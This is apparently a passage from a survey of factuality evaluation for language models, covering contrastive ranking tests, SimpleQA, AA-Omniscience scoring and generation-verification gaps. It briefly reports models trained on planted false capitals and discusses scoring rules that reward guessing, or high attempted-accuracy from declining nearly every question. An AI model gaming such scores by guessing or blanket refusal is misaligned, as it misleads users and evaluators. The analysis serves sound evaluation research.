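Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, analyse mathematically when the two kinds of test conflict. Their subject is whether models use the pronouns that a person has declared, but the same analysis applies to any sentence in which one word is at stake. A ranking test picks the word w with the highest value of

Pr(w | before) · Pr(after | before, w)

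where "before" and "after" are the parts of the sentence on either side of the word. When the model writes, only the first factor matters, because the rest of the sentence doesn't exist yet. If the model samples one of the candidate words, the probability that it differs from the winner of the ranking, w*, is

δ = 1 − Pr(w* | before) / Σ Pr(w | before)

where the sum covers all the candidates.

The two measures can disagree because sampling does not always choose the most probable word, as in the birthday example, or because the test sentence continues with words the model would not have written.

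Suppose a passage describes two lectures Virginia Woolf gave in 1928. The test sentence says she published a book based on them in 1929, "the year after the lectures". The probabilities below are invented.

| Year | Probability of the year | Probability of the remaining words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 0.2 | 0.010 | **0.0020** |
| 1928 | **0.5** | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| 1930 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

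The true sentence scores higher because the words after the date fit only 1929. But a model that samples the year will write 1929 one time in five, so δ is 0.8. Greedy decoding, which would have solved the problem in the birthday example, would make the model write 1928 every time here. FACTOR scores whole sentences, so the same thing can happen whenever informative words follow the edit. An evaluator could reduce the effect by scoring only the words up to the end of the edit.

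Subramonian and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test in practice. They converted three datasets so that each could test both ranking and writing, and ran them on six open models. The two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2 percent of the items. The correlation between their results was weak and often close to zero in two of the datasets, where the sentences to rank came from hand-written templates. Correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 in the third, where the sentences came from text the models had written. This supports the idea that a ranking predicts writing better when the test sentence resembles what the model would write.

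Part of the disagreement may come from the automatic scoring of the written text. The scoring uses only the first pronoun, which may refer to someone else, and counts a text without pronouns as correct. The finding is still relevant to FACTOR, whose true sentences come from documents that people wrote. FACTOR's passages may make the model more likely to write the true sentence, but the large share of neutral texts in the annotation study suggests that they often do so only slightly.

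### False answers after a right ranking

A model can also write the exact falsehood it ranked below the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained three models on false statements about the capitals of 12 countries. They then compared each model's mean log-probabilities for the true and false capitals with its written answer to the same question.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false capital 17 times, and in 10 of these cases the true capital had scored higher. Gemma-2-9B wrote the false capital when the true one had scored higher five times, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so once. No model wrote the true capital when the false one had scored higher.

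Llama and Gemma wrote their answers with greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain these cases. One possible reason is that the models often wrote a full sentence, while the test scored only the city's name. The words a model writes before the name can change which name is most probable.

The experiment covers only 12 facts, with one training run per condition, and the researchers had deliberately taught the models falsehoods. The pattern is less strict in ordinary models, since GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B sometimes wrote the truth after ranking the falsehood first. Still, both studies suggest that failing a contrastive test is better evidence about a model's writing than passing one, because a model that ranks the falsehood first will rarely write the truth, but one that ranks the truth first may well write something false.

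### Ranking statements and answering questions

The concern about probabilities is older than these experiments. By 2024, many public leaderboards scored models by the probabilities they gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared these probabilities with the answers models wrote. It tested ten open models on TruthfulQA, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and reading comprehension. Each prompt contained the question and its options. The researchers recorded which option letter had the highest probability, which option's full text did, and which option the model chose in its written response.

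On TruthfulQA, the most probable letter matched the written choice 26.4 percent of the time for LLaMA-2-7B and 82.9 percent for its chat version. The most probable full option usually matched less often. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the most probable letter matched LLaMA-1-7B's written choice 25.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The scoring method could also change a model's score greatly. The chat version of LLaMA-2-70B got 55.6 percent of the TruthfulQA questions right in writing, but 34.6 percent when scored by the probabilities of the full options.

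The option a model preferred usually matched its written answer more often in models tuned for chat than in untuned ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt, a common practice in benchmarks, made them match less often. All these models are old now. The prompt listed the options in every condition, so the study is better evidence about choosing an answer than about writing freely.

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests using 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and 88,910 questions from ten multiple-choice datasets. For the ranking test, a language model turned every option into a plain statement. For instance, a question about what clouds form became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by each option. The model being tested received each statement separately, and the one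 with the lowest perplexity counted as its answer. In the prompted test, the model received the question with all its options and replied with a letter.

As models grew, ranking accuracy improved slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results, while prompted accuracy rose steeply. Small models often ranked statements better than they answered questions, but large models were much better at answering. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had little effect on the rankings but allowed prompted accuracy to overtake ranking accuracy at a smaller model size.

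Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly makes a model better at turning its preferences into answers, and changes the preferences much less. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Ranking isolated statements may be an insensitive test, because for most models the perplexities of the two top-ranked statements were almost equal, so small differences in wording could decide which one ranked first. Errors in converting the questions into statements are a less likely cause, since two language models judged that 99 percent of a sample of statements kept the original meaning.

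In another experiment, on 51 of the models, the researchers again used probabilities but included the question and all its options in the prompt. Accuracy then rose with size about as fast as it did for prompted answers. The flat curve therefore comes from removing the question and options, not from using probabilities.

FACTOR lies between these conditions because it supplies a passage but no question or list of options. Its scores rose with model size in 2023, so the flat curve may not apply to it. Still, the study is a good reason to treat ranking scores and prompted scores as different measurements. The study does not show which better predicts open-ended writing, because replying with a letter is also very different from writing a biography.

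### Agreement between average scores

Two tests can disagree on many individual questions and still rank models in the same order. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) has models answer questions about patients' hospital records, either by choosing an option or in their own words. For questions about the content of the records, the correlation between accuracy in the two formats was 0.948 across 23 models. The prompt included the records, so this result is about reading rather than knowledge of the world.

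*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) comes closer to measuring factuality in the usual sense. It tested six chatbots on one day's news in two formats, multiple choice and written answer, with 850 question-answer pairs in each. The chatbots were right 86.9 percent of the time on multiple choice and 70.2 to 71.1 percent on written answers, depending on which language model graded them. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

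A test that offers options can therefore be good enough for comparing models but still overstate how often they would produce the fact unaided. Neither study tests the kind of ranking that FACTOR uses, and both involve answers to specific questions. They make it more plausible that a contrastive test could order models correctly, but they are no substitute for repeating FACTOR's annotation study with more than two models.

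### False variants that give themselves away

Inconsistent or implausible variants, which a model can reject without knowing the fact, also weaken the link between ranking and writing.

One remedy is to hide information that a model should need and see whether it still answers correctly. *SciCustom* (2026) did this with science questions whose wrong options a language model had written. Claude Opus 4.6 received the options and a simplified question, but not the supporting scientific text. Its accuracy fell to 22 percent, close to guessing, so the options evidently did not reveal the answer. The equivalent test for FACTOR would hide the passage, but the result would be harder to interpret because a model may already know a fact about Donne.

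Another remedy is to change only the wrong option, as *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) does with pairs of questions. One pair asks for the most diverse and abundant group of organisms on Earth, and the right answer is "prokaryotic cells". In one version the wrong option is "mild heating process", which a model can reject because it is not an organism. In the other it is "coelenterates", a group of animals that includes jellyfish. A model that passes only the easier version probably relied on the options rather than on knowledge of biology. FACTOR's procedure produces several variants of each sentence, so an evaluator could compare easy and hard ones in the same way.

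According to *DISCO* (2025), TruthfulQA's creators have issued a new version that removes outdated questions and compares the best true answer with a single "best incorrect answer". They recommend it over the original multiple-choice mode. With only two options, a model that guesses will score 50 percent, so the new scores are not directly comparable with MC1 or MC2 scores.

### Sentences from the training data

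A model that remembers a true sentence from its training data may rank that sentence first without being any more likely to state the fact in a different context. Memorization does not explain the 2023 FACTOR scores, because Muhlgay and colleagues tested their models only on documents the models had not seen. They suggest that the models had learned some of the facts from other documents, since Wikipedia articles overlap, and that some passages imply the answer, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

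Subramonian and colleagues left commercial models out of their comparison because nobody outside the companies can check whether the test data were in the training set. Outsiders can check this directly only for models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training data.

Recent source documents avoid the problem, and the news benchmark uses the most recent ones, with questions about events of the same day. But a model without web access cannot know about such events, so its score would not measure what it learned in training. New documents about older facts suit such a model better, because the wording is unfamiliar but the model has had a chance to learn the facts. Paraphrasing an existing test set takes less work, and a sharp drop in accuracy afterwards would suggest that the model had memorised the original sentences.

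### One wording and no way to decline

Even without memorisation, FACTOR lets a single sentence stand for each fact. A model may rank the truth first in that sentence and fail when the same fact appears in other words. *Truth in Contrast* addresses part of this problem with its paired openings, one calling the claim factual and the other non-factual. For a claim y, the evidence is

E(y) = log p(y | factual opening) − log p(y | non-factual opening)

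with each term averaged over the tokens of the claim. The study averages the result over five pairs of differently worded openings and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

If the mean log-probability is −2.0 after the factual openings and −2.4 after the others, E is 0.4 and the confidence is 60 percent.

The researchers tested the method on about 6,000 true and false statements in each of eight languages. In English, it scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one 77.8 percent of the time. Perplexity did so 72.4 percent of the time, and the better of two ways of asking the model directly whether a statement was true did so 74.4 percent of the time. Across all eight languages, though, the new method and direct questioning were about equal. The new method reached only 58.1 percent in Hindi, even though the statements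 were translations of the English ones. A model can therefore appear to know a fact in one language and not in another.

The five pairs differ from one another only in their openings, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a result holds for the fact in general would also have to paraphrase the claim.

Contrastive tests also give no credit for abstention. When a model has no relevant knowledge, "I don't know" serves a user better than a guess, but the score does not reflect this.

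As a possible remedy, the evaluator could use a confidence score and treat a fact as unanswered when the confidence is close to 50 percent. In practice, it is hard to choose the cutoff. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A method that gave every statement a confidence of 50 percent would score 0.25, and the method in *Truth in Contrast* was only slightly better, at 0.231 in English and 0.248 in Hindi. The cutoff would also reflect the evaluator's decision about when the model should abstain. The evaluator can find out whether the model would decline to answer only by looking at what it writes.

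### Models without available probabilities

When a company does not provide a model's probabilities, researchers can instead show the model the true and false versions of a sentence and ask it to choose. This works with any chatbot, and results on the news benchmark show that it can rank commercial models in the same order as their written answers do.

Prompted choice is a different test because the model can compare the options and eliminate the weak ones. The results of Bondielli and colleagues suggest that large, tuned models would gain most from being prompted. A commercial model's score from prompted choice is therefore not comparable with an open model's FACTOR score, and to compare the two models, an evaluator should prompt both. An evaluator can also leave out the options and prompt for the fact itself, which removes the clues in the false versions and lets the model decline to answer.

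## Short-answer tests on a controlled set of facts

Short-answer tests ask a model a question about each fact on a fixed list. They need only the model's written replies, so they work on commercial models whose owners don't release token probabilities. Grading is also easy, because an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) compares a few words with a reference answer and doesn't have to search for evidence. For these reasons, short questions have become the usual way to test commercial models on a controlled set of facts.

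### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA, the best-known set, has 4,326 questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Jason Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human trainers wrote them. Each question had to have a single answer, so trainers asked "which city" instead of "where" and "what year" instead of "when". The answer also had to stay the same over time, and trainers had to link to a web page that supported it.

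Trainers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use only questions hard enough that at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two trainers disagreed.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Half of these came from mistakes by the trainer or the grader. The other 28 revealed faults in the data, which suggests an error rate of about 3 percent. For example, one question was about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in both 2014 and 2015.

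The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. A reply that says "I don't know" or advises looking the answer up counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applies the same design to questions in Chinese and reports results for more than 40 models.

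### SimpleQA Verified

A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the original set was repetitive and contained wrong answers. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a third of its answers were dates. A model that was poor at dates would therefore have looked poor at facts in general. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions.

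| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites use controls on AI crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Drop the easiest questions | **1,000** |

Not all of these steps improved quality. Respecting publishers' wishes cost 809 questions, whether or not anything was wrong with them.

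They also changed the grading. The old grader required numbers to match to the last significant figure, which is too strict for many quantities. The new reference answers give a range. For example, the correct number of UN Volunteers is 8,282, but a model that writes 8,333 gets credit. A reply that lists several possible answers without settling on one now counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

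Models answer these questions almost perfectly when they can use search tools, so Haas and colleagues recommend the set only for testing what a model can answer from memory.

### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA's questions resemble trivia. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a test closer to professional work. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

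An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended too much on the wording of one document. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models being tested have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

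The grader, a Gemini model, uses four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a model that says it isn't certain has abstained. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

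accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer lowers it as much as a right answer raises it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model *did not get right*, not among all questions.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but hallucination rates of 81 and 64 percent respectively. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

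In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods.

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

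| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempts | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | **80%** | 80% | 100% | **60** |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | **86%** | 25% | 50 |
| Model C | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 53% | **10%** | 1 |

Model A has the highest accuracy, Model B is the most reliable when it answers, and Model C has the lowest hallucination rate. Nearly half of Model C's answers are wrong, but its hallucination rate is low because it seldom answers.

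Learning more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. If Model B learned 20 of the facts on which it now abstains, it would have 80 correct answers, 10 incorrect ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would double to 50 percent, although it would make no new errors.

Something similar happens on the real leaderboard. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent, although it is very small by 2026 standards.

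The unusual denominator also leads to misreporting. The article *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot both be shares of all answers. The 88 percent is a share of the 46 percent of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which means it was wrong on about 40 percent of all questions.

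### Scores in late 2026

The table combines version 1.1 scores from the leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026). A tilde marks figures calculated from the others without accounting for rounding.

| Model and reasoning setting | Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | **67** | **79%** | ~57% | ~12 |
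| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | 11% | ~5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | ~65% | 50% | ~17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 48% | **4%** | **~2** |

The best current models answer far more questions correctly than the best models of 2025, even allowing for the change in questions. They differ from each other mainly in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate is 50 percent.

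Gemini 4 Carbon had an even lower rate in November, at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis lists it at 4 percent, the lowest of any model. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the November 7 figure as 4.2 percent and describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time". That overstates how often the model is wrong, because the rate is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model belongs to a group that answers at least 45 percent of questions correctly, so the rate applies to at most 55 percent of the questions, and the model is wrong on at most about 2.3 percent of all questions.

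### When guessing pays

A test's scoring rule affects whether a model scores better by guessing or by abstaining. If only correct answers count, a guess can never lower the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods after training. Most influential benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will tend to produce models that guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

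Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions creates the opposite problem, because a model can score well by answering only the few questions it is most confident about. KnowRL looked successful by this measure even though the trained model declined nearly every question.

SimpleQA combines the two measures in an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With N questions, A attempts and c correct answers, it simplifies to

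F = 2c/(N + A)

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the chance of being right is q, an average of 2q to its numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected F-score when q is greater than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4 percent, so guessing would have raised its expected score whenever it had more than about a 19 percent chance of being right. Jason Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can encourage guessing.

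The F-score can also hide large differences in behaviour, which matter to anyone who acts on the answers without checking them. Haas and colleagues report F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Per 100 questions, however, Claude gave 19 right answers and 16 wrong ones, while Gemini gave 28 right and 69 wrong.

A penalty for errors makes the trade-off explicit. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, then answering pays when

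q − k(1 − q) > 0, or q > k/(1 + k)

The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 33 percent. A penalty of 9 would raise it to 90 percent. The right penalty depends on the purpose, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date.

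Kalai and colleagues propose a prompt that instructs the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and states that the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t) points. AA-Omniscience's prompt instructs models to prefer admitting ignorance to being wrong but does not state the penalty, so a cautious model might abstain at 80 percent confidence and forgo points it could have expected to earn.

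They also argue that adding separate hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in the direction they recommend by including AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index. But the index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with accuracy worth up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate worth up to 5. Because the hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers, a model can lose points by getting another question right. Suppose a model has 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5.2. It earns 7.9 + 5 × 9/21, or 10.04 points. If it then correctly answers one of the nine questions it had skipped, it earns 8.0 + 5 × 8/20, or 10.00.

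The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is persuasive, but benchmark scoring cannot be the only influence on how models behave. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku declined 75 percent of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined 1 percent, though their developers competed on much the same public benchmarks. Developers evidently have considerable freedom in how cautious they make a model. Training the same model under different scoring rules and comparing how often it guesses would be a stronger test of the argument.

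### The same questions every day

SimpleQA avoids questions whose answers change, but people often ask chatbots about current rules and figures. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report on the results. Some questions were simple and factual, and others dealt with contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff checked the replies by hand against answers the charity had prepared.

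Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* assesses factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer could also be wrong one day and right the next. Full Fact describes a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

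This kind of instability may not show up in a large benchmark's overall score. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly changed, so they run it only once for the published results. Individual answers can still change from run to run. If a model had a 60 percent chance of answering each of 3,000 questions correctly, its accuracy would typically vary by only about one percentage point between runs. But on any one question, the model would have a 48 percent chance of being right in one of two runs and wrong in the other.

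Full Fact's design has the opposite weakness, because it uses only 22 questions. Asking them every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but that is too few questions to rank chatbots on general knowledge. The questions are also about Britain, so a chatbot's results may differ on questions about other countries.

### Questions that earlier models got wrong

Test designers often keep questions because existing models failed them, as they did for TruthfulQA. This leaves room for scores to rise but can distort comparisons. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If the evaluator keeps only the 30 questions that the first model missed, that model scores zero, while the second scores about 70 percent. In practice, models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so the effect is smaller, but it still puts the models used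 for selection at a disadvantage. A newer model can then look like an improvement even if it would do no better than the old ones on the full set of questions.

SimpleQA required only one wrong answer out of four, which weakens the effect. Jason Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's models also did poorly, so the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models.

Haas and colleagues tested the same models on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, so their results can be used to look for the bias. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose harder questions for the new set. Average scores barely changed, because removing faulty questions offset the added difficulty. But GPT-4o's F-score fell by 3.5 points, and those of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 4.0 and 4.4. No other model's score fell significantly. The selection method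 is a likely cause of these falls, although balancing the topics could have contributed.

AA-Omniscience reduces the problem by trying its questions on models from many companies. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may favor models from the same family. The short-answer part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) draws on questions that interest many users, but it too keeps only those that models found difficult. A score of 50 percent on any of these tests therefore does not mean that a model gets half of people's everyday questions wrong.

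### Claims outside the question

A short-answer test checks only the fact the question asks for. In one of Haas and colleagues' examples, a model correctly names Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam in early 1949, then adds the dates of his whole term. The improved grader ignores such additions. This is sensible for testing whether the model knows the name, but if the dates were wrong, the model would still get full marks for an answer containing a false claim. AA-Omniscience avoids additions by telling models to give only the answer, so it can't show what they would have added.

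Some errors may arise only in longer text. The abstention results from HalluHard, for example, suggest that a model may include doubtful details it would decline to give if asked directly. Jason Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions correlates with accuracy in long answers. Most benchmarks cannot settle this because they test short and long answers separately, as *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) points out.

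## Experiments that test the same fact in several ways

Scores from two benchmarks are hard to compare when the benchmarks use different facts. Several research groups have therefore kept the facts the same and changed only the task, which shows directly whether two kinds of test measure the same thing.

### One question at a time, or five at once

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* introduced SLAQ, a benchmark of 3,000 facts on 600 Wikipedia topics. Half the topics come from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. Each model answers a separate question about each fact and a long question that asks for all five facts about a topic. A language model grades both kinds of answer against the same references. The researchers tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

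For fact k, let S_k be 1 if the short answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let L_k be the same for the long answer. Over N facts,

alignment = (1/N) Σ 1[S_k = L_k]

signed alignment = (1/N) Σ A_k

where A_k is 1 if both answers are correct, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if only one is correct. The two wrong answers need not match. If the right dates are 264 to 241 BCE, a model that writes "264 to 243 BCE" in one answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the other counts as aligned.

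Nearly every model had an alignment of 73 to 78 percent, though a model that got everything wrong would score 100. Signed alignment was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both. Most models scored between 30 and 50 percent in each format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions.

A hypothetical example with figures in these ranges shows what such agreement can hide. A model gets 45 of 100 facts right in short answers and 40 in long ones, and its alignment is 75 percent.

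| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the short answer** | 30 | 15 |
| **Wrong in the short answer** | 10 | 45 |

If the results from the two formats were unrelated, they would agree on about 51 facts by chance. They agree on 75, which is evidence that the formats largely measure the same thing. But of the facts this model gets right when asked directly, it gets a third wrong in the longer answer, so an evaluator who relied on the short questions would miss those errors.

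Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with question order, from 51.3 percent for the first fact to 30.1 percent for the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of handling several facts at once. Precision fell similarly in FActScore's biographies, but in both cases the later facts may simply be harder. A language model wrote each set of questions from an article, and it may have begun with the most prominent fact. Accuracy on the first fact was higher than most models' accuracy on the short questions as a whole, which supports this possibility.

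Accuracy also varied with the preceding answers. After four correct facts in a row, the next one was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent after three errors in a row. The researchers describe this as momentum, with errors leading to more errors, but a model that knows some topics better than others would produce the same pattern even if no answer influenced the next. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of the facts right on half the topics and 20 percent on the other half, and every answer is independent. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly one the model knows well, so its expected accuracy on the next fact is about 60 percent. After three errors, it is 24 percent. These figures are so close to the published ones that the runs are weak evidence of momentum. Zhao and colleagues, who deliberately inserted errors into biographies, found no general build-up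 of errors.

The researchers also switched off parts of four small models, one at a time, to find which parts each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its short and long answers shared more of these parts than when it got the fact right in only one. Using such measures of overlap, a classifier could tell the two groups of facts apart with up to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model may therefore retrieve a fact somewhat differently when it writes at length, although the study covered only 240 facts.

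SLAQ's long questions specify which facts the answer should include, so the benchmark isolates the effect of answering several questions together from the effect of the model choosing which facts to state.

### Recognising a fact before stating it

A model may also judge a proposed answer more accurately than it produces one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap, develops during training. They taught models 150 invented facts, because it is hard to count how often a real fact appears in a model's training data. One invented fact was that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari.

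The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), at two sizes each. Each model was trained on ten differently worded sentences about each fact and never saw the test questions during training. One question required the model to give the answer, such as the name of the cure. Others proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct.

Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points in training, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure with accuracy well above chance, but could almost never name it. The gap usually closed with more training, although Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers normally watch.

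The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, and larger models kept more of this ability.

Finally, the researchers replaced each answer in the training sentences with a new one. The models soon wrote the new answer and stopped writing the old one. But when asked to verify the two answers separately, they accepted both. The training text did not state that the old answer was now wrong. Real news often leaves this out too; for example, a report on a new minister may not mention the previous one.

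The verification scores are harder to interpret because the researchers paired the invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria, in the control questions. They did this because they thought a pairing of two invented names had no well-defined answer. A model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria by knowing something about malaria. Telling Hoibalbali from another invented cure for the same invented disease is harder, and success on the easier task may partly reflect familiarity with names that appeared together.

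### Larger models and the effect of guessing

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, using real facts from 2002 to 2024. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get heavy press coverage; NBA basketball scores, which get less; and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. For each fact, a model had to produce the figure, accept the true figure and reject an altered one. The first four columns below give the published results in percent, averaged over the three subjects. The last column gives the verification average corrected for guessing.

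| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts the true version | Rejects the false version | Verification average | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 34 |

The uncorrected gap between verifying and producing is 18 to 33 points. But guessing alone gets half the verification questions right and almost never produces an exact basketball score. With two possible replies instead of FACTOR's four options, the correction for guessing at an accuracy of a becomes

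k = (a − 0.5)/0.5

It reduces every gap in the table to 4 points or less and reverses the gap for two models. On average, then, these models verified about as many facts as expected if they knew exactly the facts they could produce and guessed on the rest.

The average can hide real gaps on particular facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted the true score 80 percent of the time and rejected a false one 88 percent of the time. The two verification rates average 84 percent, or 68 percent after the correction, which is still well above the 50 percent for producing the score. This fits the pattern Davidson and colleagues describe, in which the gap appears for facts with moderate coverage in the training data and disappears for those with very high or very low coverage.

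Part of the remaining gap may come from incomplete knowledge. The false scores differed from the true ones by up to ten points, so some may have shown the wrong team winning. A model that had learned only which team won could reject such a score but could not produce the right one.

More reasoning did not help the models produce facts. When the researchers raised the effort setting from low to medium, GPT 5.4 still produced 45 percent of the facts. It accepted more true statements (90 percent, up from 82) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61 percent, down from 64). GPT 5.4 mini became much more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. It accepted 91 percent of the true ones and rejected only 43 percent of the false ones.

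The two tasks also differed in how often the models abstained. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most requests to produce facts from the less-covered subjects, but no model refused a verification question. A test in which the model judges a given answer can therefore hide its willingness to say that it doesn't know.

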